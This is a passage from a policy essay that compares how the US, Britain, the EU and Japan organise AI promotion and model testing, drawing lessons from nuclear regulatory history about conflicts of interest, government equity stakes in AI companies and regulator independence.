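| Place | Who promotes AI | Who tests models | Who can forbid a release | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department and White House | CAISSI; the NSA for hacking ability | No general power; the Commerce Department can use export controls | President |
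| Britain | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, including its Sovereign AI Unit | AI Security Institute, in the same department | Nobody under a general AI law | Technology secretary, who answers to Parliament |
| European Union | European Commission, including its AI Office | AI Office | European Commission, if a model breaks the rules or poses a serious risk | The Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss |
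| Japan | AI Strategy Headquarters; METI and other ministries | Japan AI Safety Institute, in an agency under METI | Nobody under the AI promotion law | Prime minister and cabinet |

Britain's arrangement is the closest to the American one. Its AI Security Institute has much more money than CAISI, but it also relies on developers to provide their models. The Sovereign AI Unit, announced in 2025 with up to £500 million, supports and invests in British AI companies. The department that oversees both bodies has also signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic about using AI in public services. One minister is therefore responsible for investing in AI companies, finding uses for their products and testing their models. The institute does not issue licences, so the minister cannot order it to grant one, but the minister can decide its budget and priorities.

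The European Union also combines the roles, but gives its testers legal powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and tell the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for these duties. They do not need a licence to release a model. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require changes to a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, is also responsible for helping European companies develop and use AI. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, a protection that Anthropic wanted in June.

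Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes AI. It put the prime minister in charge of a headquarters that includes every cabinet minister. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines or bans. The AI Safety Institute, created in 2024, is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which METI supervises. METI also helps Japanese companies pay for the computing power to train their models. METI, which lost reactor regulation in 2012, is therefore again promoting an industry while an agency under it studies the dangers, but unlike with reactors, neither the ministry nor the agency decides whether the product may be used.

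## What the nuclear cases imply for state-backed AI

A government can have a conflict of interest over AI even if it owns no shares in AI companies, because other motives are enough to create one, as they were with nuclear power. The AEC owned no shares in the power companies it licensed, and the Japanese government did not control TEPCO until after the Fukushima accident, but officials in both countries still let plans for nuclear growth affect safety decisions. The AEC's commissioners had a legal duty to encourage nuclear power, could expect political credit for new reactors, and feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead. METI's minister had to keep Japan supplied with electricity.

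The United States already has such a conflict, although it owns no part of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to NIST, whose mission is "to promote U.S. innovation", according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. It lists speeding up AI innovation and securing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" first, and leading the country's tests of commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats second. Nothing in the request suggests that anyone has changed a test result, but a tester who found a serious fault in an American model would serve the testing aim at the expense of the promotional ones.

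The fear of falling behind in AI also has a precedent in nuclear power. In 1953 Commissioner Murray warned of a "nuclear power race". The White House describes a race for "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and says "We intend to win it" on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

That race can weaken regulators outside AI too. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies' claims of urgently needing energy have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider radiation rules. The institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* adds that the White House told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about exposure limits, both of which have reasons to want AI adopted quickly. AI explains only part of the pressure on the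 NRC, since Congress had its own reasons for wanting reactors built faster. But a government could put its AI testers in a fully separate agency and still relax reactor rules for the sake of AI.

### What a 5 per cent stake would add

Shares would add a financial motive to the political ones. Suppose a government owns 5 per cent of an AI company worth $1 trillion, so its stake is worth $50 billion. The government's testers find a danger in a new model and want the company to fix it before release. If the delay cuts the company's value by 4 per cent, the government loses $2 billion on paper.

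CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, so $2 billion would pay for the centre for 200 years. It would pay for the British institute, which has about eight times the budget, for 25 years. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its operating budget at $15 million, which would bring the first figure down to 133 years. Other assumptions change the loss a great deal:

| Government's stake | Value of each company | Fall in value | Paper loss | Years of a $10 million budget |
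|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of one company | $1 trillion | 1% | $100 million | 10 |
| 5% of one company | $1 trillion | 1% | $500 million | 50 |
| 5% of one company | $500 billion | 4% | $1 billion | 100 |
| 5% of one company | $1 trillion | 4% | $2 billion | 200 |
| 5% of each of three companies | $1 trillion | 4% | $6 billion | 600 |
| 50% of one company | $1 trillion | 4% | $20 billion | 2,000 |

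If the government held a 5 per cent stake in a trillion-dollar company, a 0.02 per cent fall in the company's value would cost the government as much as the centre's annual budget.

The row with three companies matters because, according to Axios, OpenAI wants other developers to give the government similar stakes. If the government held equal stakes in all three, officials would have less reason to favour one developer, since business that one company lost might go to another. But they would have more reason to resist a safety rule that applied to all three.

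The comparison overstates the financial pressure in some ways. The government spends a budget every year, while a paper loss disappears if the shares recover after the release. A loss of $2 billion is also less than 0.03 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the US government spends each year. The government already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, which gives it a larger financial interest in a profitable AI company than a 5 per cent stake would. But the tax applies to every company, so the government loses little revenue if a delay moves business from one American developer to another.

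The calculation also leaves out any harm that the company would never have to pay for. Suppose the delay reduces by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of such harm. The expected benefit to the public is $5 billion, but it would not appear in any accounts, while the government could see its $2 billion loss the same day. A fair assessment should also consider the other shareholders' $38 billion loss, though rivals might gain part of it. A regulator could reasonably decide either way. A stake could even encourage caution, because an accident would lower the share price, but only if investors expected the company to lose money from it, and only by as much as they expected it to lose.

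The political value of the shares is harder to estimate. Trump has boasted about the gain on the government's Intel stake. The Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel for their chips. Lutnick might have done this anyway, because the government wanted a strong American chipmaker for security reasons. But the calls show how easily an official can end up promoting a company the government partly owns. The podcast counts 30 government investments worth $26.7 billion. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, made 17 of them.

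### Eight tests for an AI regulator

The nuclear record suggests eight questions to ask about any body that tests or regulates AI. The table applies them to a hypothetical government whose investment department holds the 5 per cent stake and also employs the testers.

| Test | Evidence from nuclear power | The hypothetical government |
|---|---|---|
| Separate head | One minister was responsible for both NISA and energy supply | Fails, because one minister answers for the shares and the testers |
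| Protected tenure | NRC commissioners had fixed terms, but a president dismissed one in 2025 | Fails unless a law protects the chief tester and courts uphold it |
| Own budget | Regulation got 3.8 per cent of the AEC's civilian reactor and regulatory money in 1969 | Fails if the minister divides the department's money |
| Own research | Stephen Hanauer could not order a repeat of the semiscale tests | Passes only if testers choose their experiments and control enough computing power |
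| Power to stop | The NSC could only advise, while the NRA refused Tsuruga 2 | Fails if testing is voluntary; if the minister has the power, the first failure becomes more serious |
| Duty to publish | The AEC hid its 1965 accident study | Could pass if the legislature required publication |
| Career rules | NISA's officials could return to other parts of METI | Fails if a tester's next job may be in the investment office |
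| Outside review | Congress made the ACRS permanent and its reports public in 1957 | Could pass if the reviewers had no ties to the department or the company |

The government could meet most of these criteria without moving the testers, but not the first, because a minister responsible for both the shares and the testers can settle conflicts between those responsibilities in private.

This complicates the power to stop a model. Testers who can only advise may end up like the NSC, which left severe accidents largely to the companies. But if the minister who holds the shares also decides on releases, every approval will look suspicious, and so will every delay to a rival company. It would be better to appoint a separate head before creating the power. In the meantime, a law could let the testers impose a short delay, after which an authority with no responsibility for the investment would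 have to decide.

Publication and outside review need less reorganisation. ABC News contrasts AI with cars, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets national standards. AI testers could publish results without the power to set standards. Some findings would help attackers, as the NRC feared when it kept its B.5.b order secret. The testers could still publish their overall judgement, the date they reached it and the company's response, while showing the details only to reviewers with security clearance.

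Funding is less simple, since a minister can still control a large budget, as in Britain. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may sincerely want competent testers, and it may also prefer them to a regulator with stronger powers.

Career rules for AI testers would have to differ from Japan's. NISA's officials had reason to think about their next job in the ministry, while an AI tester is more likely to leave for a developer that pays far more. A no-return rule that covered only government departments would not prevent this, and a complete ban on jobs with developers would drive away people the testing body needs. A narrower rule could require testers to disclose job talks with a developer and stop working on its models while the talks continue.

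Protected tenure is the hardest test for the United States to meet. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could create an AI commission with fixed terms but could not count on the courts to stop a president from dismissing its members. The duty to publish therefore matters more there, because a president who dismissed a commissioner could not withdraw a report the public had already read.

### Where AI differs from nuclear power

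These tests assume that AI resembles nuclear power closely enough for nuclear history to be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Domestic safety regulation was a relatively new subject among them, and several authors recommended a single external oversight body. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because the differences help show which policies will not work for AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the analogy with fission "breaks down rather quickly" but that some institutions descended from the AEC could still help. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to a different use of nuclear history, controlling AI the way countries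 control the spread of nuclear weapons. A government can accept their objection and still learn from how it organised its reactor regulators.

Most countries have no licensing system for AI, so a conflict of interest would affect testing rather than permit decisions. PRDC needed a permit from the AEC, so there was an application, a vote and eventually a public hearing. Without licensing, officials could protect an AI company by testing its model less thoroughly, choosing a different model to test or keeping the result secret. Outsiders could not easily detect any of these choices, so a testing body needs good records even more than a licensing agency does.

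AI models are also usually easier to change than reactors. Fixing a serious fault in a finished reactor could be very expensive, which gave both the owner and the regulator a reason to defend the original design. A developer can often change or withdraw a model within days, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two in June 2026. That should make it easier to apply new rules to old models, as long as the developer has kept control of them. If it has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall the copies. Hatz notes that nuclear power has no direct equivalent of this danger.

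The speed of AI development makes careful review harder, though. The NRA took a median of about three and a half years to review the reactors it approved. Under the American order of June 2026, officials have up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it with other partners. A committee like the ACRS might still be writing its report when the next version came out. Outside reviewers would probably do more good by examining testing methods beforehand and checking a sample of completed tests afterwards.

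AI testers also agree less about what they are trying to prevent. In the emergency cooling dispute, engineers argued over whether the cladding limit should be 2,300 degrees or lower, but they agreed that the fuel must not melt. Hatz lists AI's possibly unclear safety goals among the problems for its regulators. Without an agreed limit, more depends on the testers' judgement, and a minister who wants a favourable result can more easily press for one.

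Military interest is strong in both fields, but AI is harder to divide into civilian and military parts. American law gave the NRC authority over commercial reactors, the Energy Department authority over research reactors and the Defense Department authority over military ones (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Congress gave the NRC hardly any power over the Energy Department, which kept the AEC's privilege of regulating itself. Dividing reactors this way was easier because an official can usually tell a submarine reactor from a power station, whereas a bank and an army can use the same AI model. A law that exempted every model with a military use from outside testing might exempt the most capable ones.

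The armed forces can also pressure a developer as its customer. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) recount that the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands. They point out that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. A separate tester might therefore sometimes have to protect a company's precautions from the government, as well as protect the public from the company.

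### Whether scarce experts justify combined roles at first

In 1957 the Joint Committee's staff opposed a separate regulator because most reactor experts already worked for the AEC or its contractors. AI testers are also scarce, but the argument is weaker for AI because most AI experts work for the companies, which also own the largest computers for developing models. Keeping the testers in an investment department does not give them better access to those experts or computers.

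A better version of the 1957 argument is that the testers should be near the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have powerful computers and long experience with secret work. Poneman's case for using the old nuclear institutions lends some support to this. But the department also promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, which the White House describes as uniting 15 agencies with universities, industry and the laboratories. Its testers would need a separate head for the same reasons as the Commerce Department's testers. They could still buy time on the department's computers, as the NRC paid for research at laboratories it did not own.

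A department that helps AI developers export may also get better access to their models, because developers that share models voluntarily may be more willing to deal with it than with an agency whose only job is to find faults. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on a similar exchange, since it helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) consider what AI governance can learn from this double mission. Hatz places Law among those who think it would be inappropriate simply to copy an existing institution.

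The IAEA has to offer countries something because it cannot force a sovereign state to join, but a national legislature can require a company to provide its model. Until the legislature does, a department on friendly terms with the companies may get better access than a separate agency would. This is a serious reason to keep the testers in that department, and an equally good reason to pass a law requiring access.

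*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if they need to. IFP wants more money for CAISSI so that AI developments surprise the government less often. Both positions are compatible with separating promotion from regulation. A small country, or a government that is just starting, could reasonably put all its experts in one testing body instead of spreading them across five. That body could then advise the investors, the regulators and the armed forces without reporting to any of them.

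A temporary arrangement can also last too long. In the United States, Congress kept promotion and regulation combined for years after the recruiting problem had eased. A law that combined the two roles for AI could set an end date, or require a vote to continue the arrangement once the testing staff reached a certain size. Moving the staff would be fairly easy, since Congress transferred a whole regulatory division in 1975.

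### Firewalls, or no stake at all

Some writers think governments can safely own shares in AI companies if they keep the investment away from the regulators. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a limited stake could let the public share in AI's profits and give companies more legitimacy, but warns that a government cannot credibly be "shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without clear institutional firewalls". He would put the shares in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI, and cap or suspend their voting rights. The fund would either take no board seats or give them to independent trustees whose job is purely financial. Independent regulators and courts would enforce safety rules on every company.

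Kalash's plan would meet several of the eight tests, and it would prevent the minister who supervises the testers from also managing the shares. But a president or prime minister would still want the fund to do well, especially if it paid money to voters. Non-voting shares lose as much as voting ones when a delay cuts the company's value. The plan also relies on independent regulators, which the United States does not yet have for AI.

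Kalash also says a stake must not become a backdoor bailout, and TEPCO shows why this may be hard to prevent. The Japanese government took control of the company because letting it fail would have been worse. An AI company on which hospitals and banks depended could leave a government with a similar choice after a serious accident. Kalash suggests arranging in advance for important public services to continue and for an outside party to hold the company's safety documents. Those arrangements would help a government keep the service running while letting the owners lose their money.

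Others oppose any stake. Huddleston and DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argue that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns. They also doubt that a company dependent on federal contracts and approvals can give up its shares on ordinary market terms. The hypothetical $2 billion loss supports their first point. The second is plausible because OpenAI made its offer in the summer of 2026, while it was waiting for permission to release its best models widely.

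The R Street Institute, which also favours free markets, bases its argument on the history of partly state-owned companies. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent, and used the larger stake to block a board-supported proposal to keep one vote per share. The institute also says that Deutsche Telekom used its privileged position to lobby for rules that protected its old copper network, and that Germany fell behind in broadband. The German case is closer to the problem of regulating AI because it concerns the rules for a whole industry.

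R Street goes too far when it treats every partial stake as a "golden share", which usually means a share with special rights to block decisions. France also had a law giving long-term shareholders double votes. A small stake without votes would give a government much less control. The institute itself describes mixed results at Airbus, another company with government owners.

Refusing a stake would be worthwhile, but it would remove only the financial motive. Huddleston and DeHaven want the government to act as a regulator, but they also favour light regulation and relying on existing laws. Under their proposal, a department with a mission to promote AI could end up running a small, voluntary testing programme.

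OODA Loop rejects a more ambitious "Atomic Energy Commission model", in which the federal government would own AI infrastructure and private companies would operate it. That model resembles the 1946 arrangement more than the 1954 one. A government that owned the largest computers could stop a dangerous project by refusing to run it, without a licensing law. It would also have far more to lose from its own safety decisions than a 5 per cent shareholder.

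### A regulator with no interest in progress

Devanney, a writer on nuclear power, gives the most direct defence of combining promotion and regulation in *Conflict of interest yes please*. He argues that whoever regulates a useful but dangerous technology must be responsible for both its benefits and its harms. He would rather let a market with a well-defined compensation scheme balance the two, but if a government agency has to decide, he wants it to be responsible for providing the electricity too.

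Devanney's case is stronger for France than for Japan. In the 1970s the French nuclear regulator sat inside the industry ministry and, by his account, the state utility effectively set its own safety standards. France built most of its reactors before it created a fully independent regulator in 2006, and he says those reactors harmed no member of the public. This is good evidence that combining promotion and regulation need not end in disaster, though serious accidents are so rare that we can infer little about the risk from one country's record. He also says Japan "had it right the first time", which is much harder to accept after Fukushima.

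The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, also treats the AEC as a favourable precedent. They argue that a country facing a powerful rival needs a clear, centralised system that encourages commercial development, and they credit the 1954 framework with keeping nuclear technology safe for generations. For most of that time, however, the NRC, not the AEC, regulated commercial reactors. A single clear set of federal rules is a sensible aim, and Congress could achieve it with a regulator that had no duty to promote AI.

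Devanney's concern may apply even more strongly to AI, because a delayed model might have helped doctors or scientists, and nobody will blame the regulator for discoveries that came late. Someone has to weigh those benefits, but it doesn't have to be whoever tests the models. Harvey Brooks wanted a similar split in the PRDC case, where the ACRS would judge the hazard and the commissioners would decide how much risk to accept. But the AEC tried to keep the committee's doubts secret.

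A government could apply Brooks's division of work to AI without the secrecy. The testers would publish their assessment of a model's dangers, and an elected minister who wanted it released anyway would have to sign a public explanation of why the benefits were worth the risk. Ministers might do this often, and they would sometimes be right. The arrangement would work less well for hacking abilities, because publishing the assessment could be dangerous. The minister would have to explain those decisions to a legislative committee in private.
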